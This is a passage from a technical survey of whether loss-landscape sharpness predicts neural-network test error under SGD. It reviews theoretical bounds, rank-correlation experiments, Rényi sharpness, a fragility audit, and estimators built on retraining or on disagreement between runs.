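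Here $R$ measures how widely the loss varies from example to example. For SGD, the mutual information can be infinite, so theorists analyse a copy of the weights with imaginary noise added and then pay for the difference in loss. A bound of this kind by Gergely Neu and colleagues (2021), in the form given by Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, is

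$$\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(W-\mathbb{E}W)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(W-\mathbb{E}W)\big]} \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_\Sigma(W,S) - \Delta_\Sigma(W,S')\big],$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise, $\Delta_\Sigma(W,S)$ is the average rise in loss on the training set under that noise, and $\Delta_\Sigma(W,S')$ is the rise on a fresh sample $S'$.

Flat directions allow more noise, which makes the first term smaller. Peng and colleagues improve the bound by letting the noise depend on the particular trained network and its training data. Their bound is low when the final weights vary most between training runs along flat directions. For a ResNet-18 image network on CIFAR-10, the bound followed the true gap as the batch size changed and exceeded it by only a few percentage points. An earlier bound rose as the batch size shrank, although the true gap fell.

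These numbers are far tighter than those from the stability theorems, but computing them takes more than the training set. Measuring the rise in loss on $S'$ and the curvature of the population loss requires fresh examples, and measuring the spread of the final weights requires training many networks. Anyone with enough fresh labelled images to compute the bound could use them to measure test error directly. The bound explains how flatness contributes to the gap, but it isn't an estimator in the sense of Gastpar and colleagues.

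At the edge of stability, the weights may never settle at a single minimum. Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, therefore study the set of weights that SGD keeps visiting late in training, called its attractor. They examine how much a single step stretches or shrinks small differences between weight vectors. A gradient descent step scales differences along a direction with curvature $h$ by a factor of $|1-\alpha h|$, which exceeds 1 when the curvature is negative or above the stability threshold.

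Tuci and colleagues combine the logarithms of these factors into a **sharpness dimension**, modelled on the Lyapunov dimension of chaotic systems. To compute a Lyapunov dimension, one adds the logarithms from largest to smallest, counts how many fit before the sum turns negative, and adds a fraction for the next one. With a learning rate of 0.1 and curvatures of 22, 5 and 1, the factors are 1.2, 0.5 and 0.9, which give a dimension of about 2.1. They prove a bound on the worst gap over the attractor that depends on this dimension instead of the number of weights.

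The sharpness dimension depends on the whole Hessian spectrum, so it can differ between two networks with the same largest eigenvalue. This matters because the learning rate largely fixes that eigenvalue at the edge of stability. A direction with almost no curvature has a factor near 1 and counts almost fully towards the dimension, which conflicts with the simple idea that flat is good. Tuci and colleagues report that experiments with fully connected networks and transformers support the theory, but a bound on the worst network in the attractor may be far above the error of the deployed network.

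### What decides the outcome

In the network examples, whether flat minima have low test error depends on whether a neuron can fire on a single training example without increasing sharpness. The inputs used by Wen and colleagues all lie on a sphere, as the corners of a cube do, and bias terms let each neuron separate one corner from the rest. *Flatness and Generalization* objects that both counterexamples rely on discrete data, and says its own theorems extend to networks with bias terms when the inputs are Gaussian. The objection about discrete data holds for the convex example, which needs a coordinate that is zero in every training example.

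The reply seems to be wrong for the example of Wen and colleagues. Their theorem requires only that each input be a corner of the smallest convex shape containing the training set. A set of d Gaussian points in d dimensions always satisfies this, just as three random points in space form a triangle. With bias terms, a memorizing network is therefore among the flattest on Gaussian inputs too, so the positive result appears to depend on leaving out the bias terms.

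These proofs rely less on the algorithm than the suggestion about SGD would require. Except for the information-theoretic bounds and the bounds for attractors, the positive theorems cover either every network whose sharpness is below some limit or every flattest network, whether or not SGD would reach it. They make no real use of random initialisation. But SAM's success with layer normalization shows that an algorithm can reach a network with low test error among equally flat ones, and a theorem about SGD would have to explain how this happens.

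The positive theorems also give rates instead of estimates. The table shows how much data it takes to halve each proved bound. The bounds in the first three rows are on the generalization gap, and the others are on the test loss.

| Result | Data and model | Rate | Data needed to halve the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues | One input, middle of the range | $n^{-2/5}$ | 6 times as much |
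| Liang and colleagues | Ball in 10 dimensions | $n^{-1/22}$ | 4.2 million times |
| Liang and colleagues | Lines in any dimension | $n^{-1/6}$ | 64 times |
| Wen and colleagues | Product of two bits, no bias terms | $d/n$ | 2 times |
| *Flatness and Generalization* | Multi-index, no bias terms, almost no noise | $n^{-1/2}$ at best | 4 times |

The rates leave out constants that can be very large. For inputs on 20 lines, the limit contains the factor $J^{4/m} = 20^4 = 160{,}000$. With 50,000 examples, $n^{-1/6}$ is 0.165, so their product is about 26,000 before the remaining constants are included. The labels are of size 1.

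The stability theorems limit the difference between test loss and training loss, so even with small constants, they would support training loss as the estimate of test loss, and the sharpness ceiling would affect only the margin of error. They also allow any bounded labels, including random ones, so they have the same weakness as bounds based on capacity. If SGD stayed under the same sharpness ceiling with true and random labels, a theorem of this kind for the running example would need a margin of error of about 90 points. The multi-index theorem avoids this problem because it restricts the labels as well as the inputs.

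## Testing sharpness measures on trained networks

None of the theorems covers an ordinary image classifier trained on photographs with SGD, so only experiments can show how well sharpness estimates test error for such networks. Researchers have trained many thousands of networks and compared their sharpness with their generalization gaps. Most researchers score a measure by how well it ranks the networks by generalization gap, and the score depends heavily on which networks they compare.

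### How researchers score a measure

The most common score is **Kendall's rank correlation**, $\tau$. For every pair of networks, one checks whether the sharper network also has the larger gap. With $N$ networks, sharpness values $s_i$ and gaps $g_i$,

$$\tau = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{sign}(s_i-s_j)\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i-g_j).$$

The score $\tau$ is 1 if every pair agrees and $-1$ if every pair disagrees. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$, so a score of 0.6 means sharpness orders 80% of the pairs correctly.

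Suppose an engineer trains four networks, using two learning rates and two strengths of weight decay.

| Network | Learning rate | Weight decay | Gap | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | weaker | 10 points | 50 |
| B | first | stronger | 8 points | 60 |
| C | second | weaker | 5 points | 10 |
| D | second | stronger | 3 points | 20 |

Sharpness ranks four of the six pairs correctly. The exceptions are (A, B) and (C, D), so $\tau = (4-2)/6 = 1/3$, which looks like a weak but useful signal.

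The picture changes if we compare only networks that differ in one setting. A and C differ only in learning rate, and so do B and D. Sharpness orders both pairs correctly, so $\tau$ across learning rates is 1. A and B differ only in weight decay, and so do C and D. Sharpness orders both pairs wrongly, so $\tau$ across weight decays is $-1$. An engineer who used sharpness to choose the weight decay would pick the worse network every time. The average over the two settings is 0. Theorists call this average the granulated Kendall coefficient:

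$$\Psi = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\psi_i,$$

where $m$ is the number of settings and $\psi_i$ is the average $\tau$ over groups of networks that differ only in setting $i$.

A stricter score uses the worst case across "environments". An environment is one kind of change to the set-up, such as changing from one particular learning rate to another. The **sign error** in an environment is the share of cases in which the measure and the gap move in opposite directions. In the example, the sign error is 0 for the change of learning rate and 1 for the change of weight decay. The average is 1/2, but the measure's robust score is the worst case, 1.

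None of these scores depends on the size of the gaps. If network A had a gap of 60 points instead of 10, all the scores would stay the same, but the best straight line through the four points would be off by 33 points for that network. A low score doesn't rule out decent numerical estimates. The best line through the original four points predicts gaps of 8.1, 9.1, 3.9 and 4.9 points, each within 2 points of the truth, although $\Psi$ is 0.

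### The two studies that set the protocols

Yiding Jiang and co-authors at Google ran the first large comparison, in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and tested more than 40 measures on them. They tried three settings each for learning rate, batch size, dropout, weight decay, optimizer, depth and width, and trained all $3^7 = 2{,}187$ combinations five times. Every run stopped at the same training loss so that differences in how well the networks fit their training data wouldn't distort the comparison.

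Jiang and co-authors introduced the granulated coefficient for this study. Sharpness-based measures, including ones derived from PAC-Bayes bounds, did best overall. Many measures based on the size of the weights did badly, and some tended to fall when the generalization gap rose. This result did a lot to restore interest in sharpness. However, it averages over changes of architecture and optimizer, so it doesn't show how sharpness behaves when the training procedure stays the same.

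Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, Daniel Roy and co-authors introduced the worst-case sign error in their 2020 NeurIPS paper. They tested 24 measures based on those of the Google study, making 1.6 million ranking comparisons. They varied the learning rate, network depth and width, and training set size on two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). For every measure, including the sharpness measures, they found at least one environment in which it always moved in the wrong direction. They also note that an average score would sometimes have hidden this failure.

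Judging measures by their worst case is strict, since a measure fails if it does badly in a single environment. When the comparison covered only SVHN, some measures were quite reliable in 90% of the environments. For the suggestion about SGD, it matters little if a measure fails when the depth changes, because a known algorithm includes a known architecture, but it would matter a great deal if the measure failed when only the training data change.

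A more recent retest suggests that the early success of sharpness depended on the choice of networks. *Rényi Sharpness* (ICLR 2026) includes among its baselines a PAC-Bayes flatness measure from the Google study, $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the largest weight noise that keeps the average training loss below 0.1. Its comparisons kept the architecture fixed within each task, and the measure's $\tau$ ranged from $-0.53$ to 0.46 across six tasks.

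### Changing one part of the training procedure

The clearest evidence that sharpness might predict test error for SGD but not for other algorithms comes from *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization for deep neural networks* (2021), by Shuofeng Zhang, Ard Louis and two co-authors. They trained networks on correctly labelled images plus an extra set of wrongly labelled ones. Enlarging the extra set raised test error, though the networks still fitted all the correctly labelled images. With plain SGD, flatter networks had lower test error. This relation could break down with Adam or Entropy-SGD, a variant of SGD that looks for wide valleys in the loss.

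This pattern fits Gastpar and colleagues' suggestion that sharpness might be a good estimator for SGD alone. However, the experiment shows only a correlation, and nobody converted the sharpness values into estimates of the error rate.

The difference between optimizers may arise partly because Adam keeps changing the scale of the weights after the network has fitted its data. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis's paper on fragile measures, several PAC-Bayes measures kept rising slowly under Adam after training accuracy reached 100%, but stayed flat under SGD with momentum. The networks had similar test error in both cases.

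Simran Kaur, Jeremy Cohen and Zachary Lipton showed in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* that larger learning rates lowered the largest eigenvalue at every batch size, but sometimes stopped improving test accuracy at large batch sizes. When they raised the learning rate and the batch size together, the eigenvalue changed and the test accuracy did not. The edge of stability explains why the eigenvalue fell, since the sharpness follows the threshold $2/\alpha$ down as the learning rate $\alpha$ rises, whether or not the network's predictions improve.

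Sharpness also failed to track test error under other changes to training. Sharpness-aware minimization gave smaller eigenvalues at every batch size, but its accuracy advantage also vanished at the larger ones. Very strong dropout lowered the eigenvalue but harmed accuracy, and batch normalization improved accuracy without consistently lowering the eigenvalue. An estimator that uses the learning rate, batch size and regularization could in principle correct for these effects, but it would need a separately fitted rule for each combination of settings.

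Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness, which doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, on newer architectures, mostly transformers. These included image classifiers trained on ImageNet, versions of the image-and-text model CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, and versions of the language model BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Sharpness did not correlate well with generalization overall. It correlated better with training settings such as the learning rate, which helped generalization in some set-ups and hurt it in others. In several cases, sharper networks made fewer mistakes on data from a different source than the training data. The researchers also used a simple model to show that the right measure of sharpness depends strongly on the data.

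*Rényi Sharpness* repeats two of these set-ups. For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, adaptive sharpness had a $\tau$ of $-0.59$ or $-0.55$, depending on how it bounds the change in the weights. For 72 fine-tuned CLIP models, the values were $-0.34$ and $-0.23$. The paper used the search radius with the highest correlation for each task, which favors adaptive sharpness, but the sharper transformers still mostly had smaller gaps.

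*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) tests the effect of regularization by training networks with and without weight decay, data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and SAM. The networks were trained on CIFAR and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The paper measures sharpness in three ways, two of which are unaffected by rescaling the layers. The regularized networks often ended at sharper minima than the unregularized ones and still generalized better. This was true even of SAM, which is designed to find flat regions.

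For CIFAR-10, Mason-Williams and colleagues plotted 240 trained networks for each of two architectures, ResNet-18 and VGG19, using two batch sizes and two learning rates. Flatness correlated strongly with a small generalization gap among networks trained without regularization, but not among those trained with both augmentation and SAM. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses in the pooled data. The four networks A to D show the same effect.

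Mason-Williams and colleagues interpret sharpness as a sign of how complex the learned function is, but a simpler explanation may account for part of their result. One of their measures, the Fisher–Rao norm, multiplies the gradient of the loss by the weights, and the gradient shrinks towards zero as a network becomes certain of its training labels. This effect lowers sharpness late in training. Augmentation and weight decay prevent that certainty, so an unregularized network could look flatter even if it generalizes worse.

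The result on unregularized networks is encouraging for plain SGD, but the comparison varied the training set-up, not the data source. It also gives no way to convert a sharpness value into an error rate.

### Unevenness of the curvature

The strongest recent correlations come from a measure that ignores how steep the loss is. Qiaozhe Zhang, Jun Sun and Yingzhuang Liu, in *Rényi Sharpness*, start from the Hessian of the loss with respect to one layer's weights. They divide each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ by the trace, so that the results $p_i$ add up to 1 like probabilities, and compute the Rényi entropy of order $a$:

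$$H_a = \frac{1}{1-a}\log\sum_i p_i^{\,a}, \qquad a>0,\ a\neq 1.$$

**Rényi sharpness** is $-H_a$. The entropy is highest when all the eigenvalues are equal, so an even spectrum counts as flat and an uneven one as sharp.

For a layer with four weights and eigenvalues 1, 1, 1 and 1, each $p_i$ is 1/4, and the Rényi sharpness is $-\log 4 = -1.39$ for any order. With eigenvalues 100, 1, 1 and 1, it is $-0.50$ for order 0.5 and $-0.08$ for order 1.5. With eigenvalues 100, 100, 100 and 100, it is $-1.39$ again, although the loss rises a hundred times as fast as in the first case. Rényi sharpness therefore measures how uneven the eigenvalues are, rather than how fast the loss rises, which is the usual sense of sharpness. This has two advantages. Rescaling a layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same number, which leaves the measure unchanged. And the learning rate limits only the largest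 eigenvalue at the edge of stability, so the relative sizes of the others can still vary with the data.

Zhang, Sun and Liu trained ResNet18, ResNet34 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which gave six tasks. They used Adam and SGD with momentum, raised the learning rate and batch size together through three levels, and tried five strengths of weight decay, or six on TinyImageNet. That makes 30 networks per task, or 36 on TinyImageNet. They trained each network for 200 passes through the data, with augmentation, and then measured sharpness on up to 2,000 unaltered training images. The table gives $\tau$ between each measure and the gap in loss.

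| Task | Rényi, single layers | Rényi, whole network | Hessian trace | Noise tolerance ($1/\sigma^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.59 to 0.78 | 0.48 | $-0.05$ | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 0.63 to 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, transformer | 0.45 to 0.79 | 0.68 | $-0.65$ | $-0.39$ |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 0.51 to 0.89 | 0.78 | $-0.54$ | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet34 | 0.62 to 0.92 | 0.79 | $-0.32$ | 0.27 |
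| TinyImageNet, ResNet18 | 0.63 to 0.86 | 0.83 | $-0.76$ | $-0.53$ |

The Rényi measure correlated positively with test error in every task and for every layer. The trace had almost no correlation with test error on two tasks and a negative correlation on the other four. On TinyImageNet, it ranked 88% of the pairs of networks in the wrong order.

The measure still scored well in harder comparisons. When Zhang, Sun and Liu added two more kinds of augmentation to the CIFAR-10 experiment, which quadrupled the number of networks, the measure scored 0.63 and 0.70 on the last two layers. It scored 0.82 on the 56 ImageNet transformers, and its last-layer version scored 0.67 on the 72 CLIP models.

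For each plot, they chose the order $a$ with the highest correlation. That choice requires the true gaps, which an engineer without held-out data doesn't have. They suggest using $a = 0.5$ for spectra with several separate clusters of eigenvalues and $a = 1.5$ for the rest. This rule picked the same side of 1 as the best order in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. With orders chosen this way, the average correlation over layers was still roughly 0.5 to 0.8, depending on the task, so the problem seems limited.

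The theory behind the measure is weaker than the experiments and doesn't explain why the measure works. Zhang, Sun and Liu derive the measure from a PAC-Bayes bound that grows with the determinant of the layer's Hessian. For a fixed trace, the determinant is largest when all the eigenvalues are equal. With a trace of 103, four equal eigenvalues have a log-determinant of 13.0, against 4.6 for the eigenvalues 100, 1, 1 and 1. The original bound is therefore smaller for uneven spectra. The Rényi version is smaller for even ones only because the derivation treats the trace as a constant and replaces the part of the log-determinant that depends on the spectrum's shape with a looser upper limit that changes in the opposite direction. In their experiments, the log-determinant of the whole network's Hessian correlated negatively with the gap on all six tasks, from $-0.20$ to $-0.61$.

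The suggestion also requires keeping the training algorithm fixed and varying the dataset, but the comparisons mix SGD with Adam and keep the dataset fixed. The plots still allow a rough comparison across datasets. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the whole-network Rényi sharpness runs from about $-4$ to $-2$ and the gap in loss from about 0.2 to 0.4. The ranges are about $-5$ to $-3$ and 1.0 to 1.75 on CIFAR-100, and about $-6$ to $-4$ and 3 to 4 on TinyImageNet. Networks with higher Rényi sharpness have larger gaps within each dataset, but the relation reverses across datasets, where TinyImageNet has the largest gaps and the lowest sharpness.

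The values aren't strictly comparable, because the order $a$ can differ between plots and the TinyImageNet network has a slightly different first layer. The number of classes is a likely cause of the reversal. The Hessian of a trained classifier usually has about as many large eigenvalues as there are classes, and more large eigenvalues make the spectrum more even. A curve that predicts the gap from Rényi sharpness on CIFAR-10 would therefore give the wrong gap on CIFAR-100, even with the same architecture and training settings.

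### Different sharpness at the same test error

If two networks have the same test error, a good estimator should give them nearly the same estimate. Zhang and Louis turned this requirement into a score, as part of what they call a fragility audit. Take all pairs of runs on the same dataset and architecture whose test errors differ by at most $\Delta$. For a measure $C$, the **conditional measure spread** is

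$$\text{CMS} = \operatorname{median}\,\big|\log C_r - \log C_s\big|,$$

where $r$ and $s$ are the two runs in a pair. If the spread is 0.69, the measure typically differs by a factor of two between networks that do equally well. A second score isolates the effect of the settings. It takes the spread between runs with different settings and subtracts the spread between runs that differ only in their random seed.

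The experiments used two datasets, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (small greyscale images of clothing), and three architectures. Each of the six combinations was trained with seven learning rates, two optimizers (Adam and SGD with momentum) and two stopping rules, with eight seeds per setting. The table gives the median spreads as factors.

| Measure | Test errors within 1 point | Test errors within 5 points |
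|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sharpness, noise scaled to each weight | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Sharpness, equal noise on all weights | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| PAC-Bayes measure (weight length and noise) | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 2.9 | 3.9 |

The audit's lead example is the path norm, which adds up products of squared weights along the paths through the network. On one architecture, cutting Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm from around 0.1 to more than 100,000, while test error barely changed. Sharpness tracked test error much better. One version of sharpness used here is $1/(\sigma\sqrt n)$, where $\sigma$ is the noise the network tolerates and $n$ is the number of training examples. The other scales the noise to the weights.

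A factor of 1.5 still matters for an error estimate. In the earlier PAC-Bayes example, a network that tolerated noise of 0.1 had a complexity term of 22 points. A network with the same test error and the same distance from its starting weights, but 1.5 times less noise tolerance, would have a complexity term of about 34 points. The scaled version would reduce this difference but not remove it.

For these sharpness measures, the second score was about as large as the first or larger, so most of the spread came from the settings and relatively little from the random seed. This should help an estimator that knows the algorithm, because once the learning rate, optimizer and stopping rule are fixed, sharpness probably varies less between runs with the same test error than the table suggests. The audit doesn't report the seed-only spread separately, so it isn't clear how much less.

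A measure can also get a perfect score while giving no information about test error. The number of weights is an example, because it never changes within an architecture. Zhang and Louis acknowledge this and describe stability as necessary but not sufficient.

They answer several objections. The first is that optimizers change what a network learns, so a measure ought to respond to them. They agree, and say they object only when a measure changes while test error and predictions stay nearly the same. Another objection is that normalized versions of these measures deal with the problem. They reply that even the normalized versions changed direction after small adjustments. Their own scores for sharpness partly support the objection, since scaling the noise to the weights cut the typical factor from 1.5 to 1.3. A third objection concerns their preferred baseline, a bound based on the probability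 that random weights fit the data. The bound ignores the optimizer, so it is stable partly because it leaves out things that can matter.

Part of the audit is a proof about networks with normalization layers, whose output does not change when all the weights are multiplied by a constant $c$. This multiplication divides the gradient by $c$ and the Hessian by $c^2$. Zhang and Louis prove that training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay passes through exactly the same functions as training with an exponentially growing learning rate and a suitably adjusted weight decay. The growing learning rate makes the weights larger. If they end up ten times as large, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is a hundred times smaller and the test error is identical.

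In one experiment with a fully connected network on MNIST (handwritten digits), several PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude as the learning rate grew faster, while the test error barely changed. An estimator that uses only the final weights needs an invariant measure to correct for this. If the estimator also uses the learning rate schedule, it can multiply the eigenvalue by the learning rate. This product stays constant because the learning rate grows by the same factor of $c^2$ by which the eigenvalue shrinks.

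### Changing the labels and the images

In the running example, an estimator has to distinguish the network trained on true labels from the one trained on random labels, so it is not enough to rank networks trained on one dataset.

In 2017, Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues tested sharpness on networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 with true or random labels. They measured it as the worst rise in loss within a small box around the trained weights, and it did not reliably separate the two kinds of network. In some comparisons, the networks trained on random labels were less sharp. The researchers argued that sharpness has to be combined with the size of the weights, as it is in a PAC-Bayes bound.

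Zhang and Louis tested such a combination. Their measure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2}{4\sigma^2} + \log\frac{n}{\gamma} + 10\right)},$$

where $\|w\|$ is the length of the weight vector and $\gamma$ is the permitted probability of failure. They trained the image network ResNet-50 on 10,000 images and replaced a growing share of the labels with wrong ones. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, the measure stayed between about 12 and 13 throughout. With Adam at the same learning rate it rose from about 3.6 to 4.7, and with Adam at 0.001 it traced a shallow U around 8.

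An upper limit of 12 on the error rate is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The measure could still be useful after calibration if it rose steadily with the share of wrong labels. It did so under Adam at the higher learning rate, but it hardly changed under SGD.

They also kept the architecture and settings fixed and switched between MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Test error differed clearly between the datasets and was lowest on MNIST, but the measure gave almost the same value for all three at every training-set size, both with Adam and with SGD with momentum.

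The most informative test in the audit uses shuffled pixels. Zhang and Louis trained networks on 10,000 MNIST images with two classes. In one version, they shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way. This doesn't change the task for a fully connected network, which treats all pixels alike, but it makes the task harder for ResNet-50, which relies on neighbouring pixels. In another version, they shuffled each image independently at random, which destroys the usable information. The table shows the results for SGD with one stopping rule.

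| Network | Pixels | Test error | PAC-Bayes measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | original | 3.2% | 1.535 |
| Fully connected | same shuffle | 3.2% | 1.534 |
| Fully connected | independent shuffles | 49.8% | 2.400 |
| ResNet-50 | original | 2.5% | 15.13 |
| ResNet-50 | same shuffle | 5.6% | 12.53 |
| ResNet-50 | independent shuffles | 46.0% | 12.48 |

For the fully connected network, the measure behaved as suggested, staying the same when the task stayed the same and rising when the information disappeared. For ResNet-50, it failed. The network with the lowest error had the highest value, and two networks whose test errors differ by 40 points had values within half a percent of each other. Any estimate that depends smoothly on this value would be off by about 20 points for at least one of those two networks.

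The measure combines weight length with noise tolerance, so these experiments don't isolate sharpness. A network trained on useless data might tolerate less noise but have shorter weights, and the two changes could cancel out in the measure. The audit gives separate spread scores for the pure sharpness measures but discusses the data experiments mainly in terms of the combined measure.

Sharpness can also change when test error doesn't. Mason-Williams and colleagues built simple two-class problems and varied how tightly the boundary between the classes had to fit. The networks always classified new points perfectly, but they ended at sharper minima when the boundary was tighter. An estimator based on sharpness would therefore have to predict zero test error at several different sharpness values. It could do so correctly unless networks trained on another task reached the same values with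 higher test error.

In contrast, flatness tracked test error under plain SGD in the 2021 experiment with extra wrongly labelled images, which held the optimizer fixed and changed the training data. Its networks all had to fit the same correctly labelled images alongside the wrongly labelled ones, so they faced variations on one problem. The shuffling experiment changed the images themselves, and the dataset swap changed the whole task. Sharpness may well reflect wrong labels within one problem without giving comparable values for different problems.

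### The experiment that would test the suggestion

A direct test would use SGD with a fixed architecture, learning rate, batch size and stopping rule. It would train networks this way on many datasets, use some of the datasets to fit a rule that predicts error rate from sharpness, and check the rule's predictions on the others. The result, for example that predictions fell within 3 percentage points of the true error rate on 95% of the new datasets, could be compared directly with the definition of an estimable algorithm.

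No study described here does all of this. The large comparisons by Jiang and co-authors and in *Rényi Sharpness* compute each score on fixed data while varying the training procedure. The NeurIPS paper varies the training-set size and dataset, but scores only the direction of the change. Cheng and colleagues fitted the size of the gap, but on one dataset at a time, and did not test the fitted line on new networks. The 2021 experiment comes closest to a positive result, and the audit's dataset swaps and shuffled images come closest to a negative one. Both hold the algorithm fixed and change the data, but neither converts a sharpness value into an error rate.

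The outcome would depend largely on the choice of datasets. If they were random halves of CIFAR-10 with true labels, the test error would hardly vary, and a rule that ignored sharpness and always predicted the average test error would do well. If they ranged from true to random labels, the same rule would be off by tens of percentage points. Datasets that mix true and random labels in varying proportions are probably the most useful, because the test error then varies widely and an estimator can't do well by always predicting the same value.

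The test would also need to compare sharpness with simpler measures. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found that the network in the running example took somewhat longer to fit random labels than true ones, so the number of training steps gives some information about the labels. If a rule based on that number predicted test error as well as sharpness did, measuring the curvature would be unnecessary.

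## Estimators that use the training algorithm without sharpness

Anyone who can rerun the training algorithm can leave out examples, change the random seed, add noise to the weights, or replace the algorithm with one whose errors are easier to predict. Researchers have built estimators or bounds from all of these, so sharpness is worth using only if it is more accurate or takes less computation.

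### Retraining with examples left out

In **leave-one-out** estimation, the engineer removes one training example, trains on the rest, and checks whether the network labels the removed example correctly. Repeating this for every example gives an error rate, but on CIFAR-10 it would take 50,000 training runs, so in practice engineers remove larger groups. Splitting the images into ten groups of 5,000 and leaving out one group at a time takes ten extra runs, and each image is still tested once. Unlike a validation set, this method lets the final network train on all the labels.

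In the running example, chance differences between images would typically shift the estimate by about 0.16 percentage points if the mistakes were independent. The networks also train on fewer images than the final network, so they usually do slightly worse. If test error varied with the amount of data as it did in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiment on handwritten digits, removing a tenth of the images would raise an error of 14.25% to about 14.9%.

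The leave-one-out estimate works for loss-stable algorithms, but not for the parity learner that always picks the smallest subset. With the training inputs 100, 010 and 001 and a true function that depends on the first and third bits, the learner's test error is zero. Leaving out 100 or 001 makes it choose a different function, which mislabels the missing example, so the leave-one-out estimate is 67%. An engineer can check for such changes by removing 10% and then 20% of the data and comparing the results, but the learned function might still change when the last few examples are added.

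Stability also has a long history in proofs. *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* (2013) credits Devroye and Wagner with introducing the idea, and argues that its uniform version is too restrictive because several natural algorithms violate it. The strongest guarantees use that version. Let $\mu$ be the most that swapping one training example can change the loss on any example, with losses between 0 and 1. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the test error is within a constant times

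$$\sqrt{\left(\mu + \tfrac{1}{n}\right)\ln\tfrac{1}{\gamma}}$$

of the training error. The average gap can't exceed $\mu$, so an algorithm with a gap of 14 points has a $\mu$ of at least 0.14. The square root is then at least 0.37 before the logarithm and the constant. For a network that interpolates, leaving out examples is much more informative than this bound.

### How far the weights move when the data change

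Retraining also shows how much the weights depend on the particular training set. Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025), in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*, relate this to the generalization gap. Let $w$ be the trained weights and $w^{(i)}$ the weights that the same run would reach if a fresh example replaced example $i$. Their approximation is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}] \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Tr}(HV)\big], \qquad V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[(w^{(i)}-w)(w^{(i)}-w)^\top\big].$$

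The Hessian $H$ appears here only in combination with $V$, called the algorithmic variability. A sharp direction adds little to the gap if the weights hardly move along it when the data change.

They illustrate this with an artificial two-dimensional problem, where the training loss has a good minimum and a spurious one that exists only because of the particular examples sampled. In the case they plot, the spurious minimum is both deeper and wider, so a rule that prefers flat minima would choose it. SGD went to the good minimum, where the gradients of different batches agreed better. Averaged over all the samples and starting points, the test loss was 5.3 for SGD and between 11 and 14 for gradient descent with and without added noise.

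However, the formula's estimate of the gap can be wrong by a large factor. Suppose each data point $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the model is a single number $w$, and the loss is $(w-z)^2/2$. Training returns the sample average, and the expected gap is exactly $1/n$. Swapping one example changes the average by at most $2/n$, and the formula gives $1/n^2$. With 100 examples, the estimate is 0.0001 and the true gap is 0.01. The derivation assumes that training makes the *average* gradient small, but it also treats the gradient of each example as small, and here those gradients have a size of about 1.

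Computing $V$ directly would take fresh labelled examples and a training run for every swap. As a stand-in, Lan and colleagues use the variation of gradients between batches, which covers one of the two parts of an upper bound on the variability. They add penalties based on both parts to the training loss, but don't turn the stand-in into an estimate of test error. For a small image network on FashionMNIST, a penalty based on the second part lowered the test loss when they tuned its strength, but made training take about 2.2 times as long.

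### Disagreement between two runs

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained the same architecture twice on the same data. They changed only the starting weights or the order of examples, which is simpler than changing the data. They then measured how often the two networks gave different labels to new, unlabelled images. If each network has a test error of 14%, the two could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 28% of images. In their experiments, the disagreement rate was close to the test error.

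They tested variants of the image network ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, changing settings such as width, depth and batch size. For two runs on the same data, the test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement. $R^2$ and Kendall's $\tau$ between the two were generally above 0.85, but fell to about 0.7 and 0.6 when computed only among networks trained with data augmentation, or only among those trained without it. The method worked roughly as well when they trained on only 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and the test error was 50% to 60%.

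The disagreement rate between two networks trained with the same algorithm estimates test error directly, without the fitted curve needed to convert sharpness into an error rate. Computing it requires one more training run and a set of unlabelled images, and uses only the networks' predictions.

The explanation depends on **calibration**. Jiang and colleagues proved that average disagreement equals average test error when the collection of runs is calibrated, meaning that among the inputs for which a given share of runs predict a class, the same share belong to that class. For example, suppose that in a two-class problem, 90% of all possible runs predict "cat" on each of a set of inputs. Two random runs disagree on such an input with probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$. If 90% of these inputs are cats, a random run is wrong on $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$ of them. The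 same equality holds for every other share of votes.

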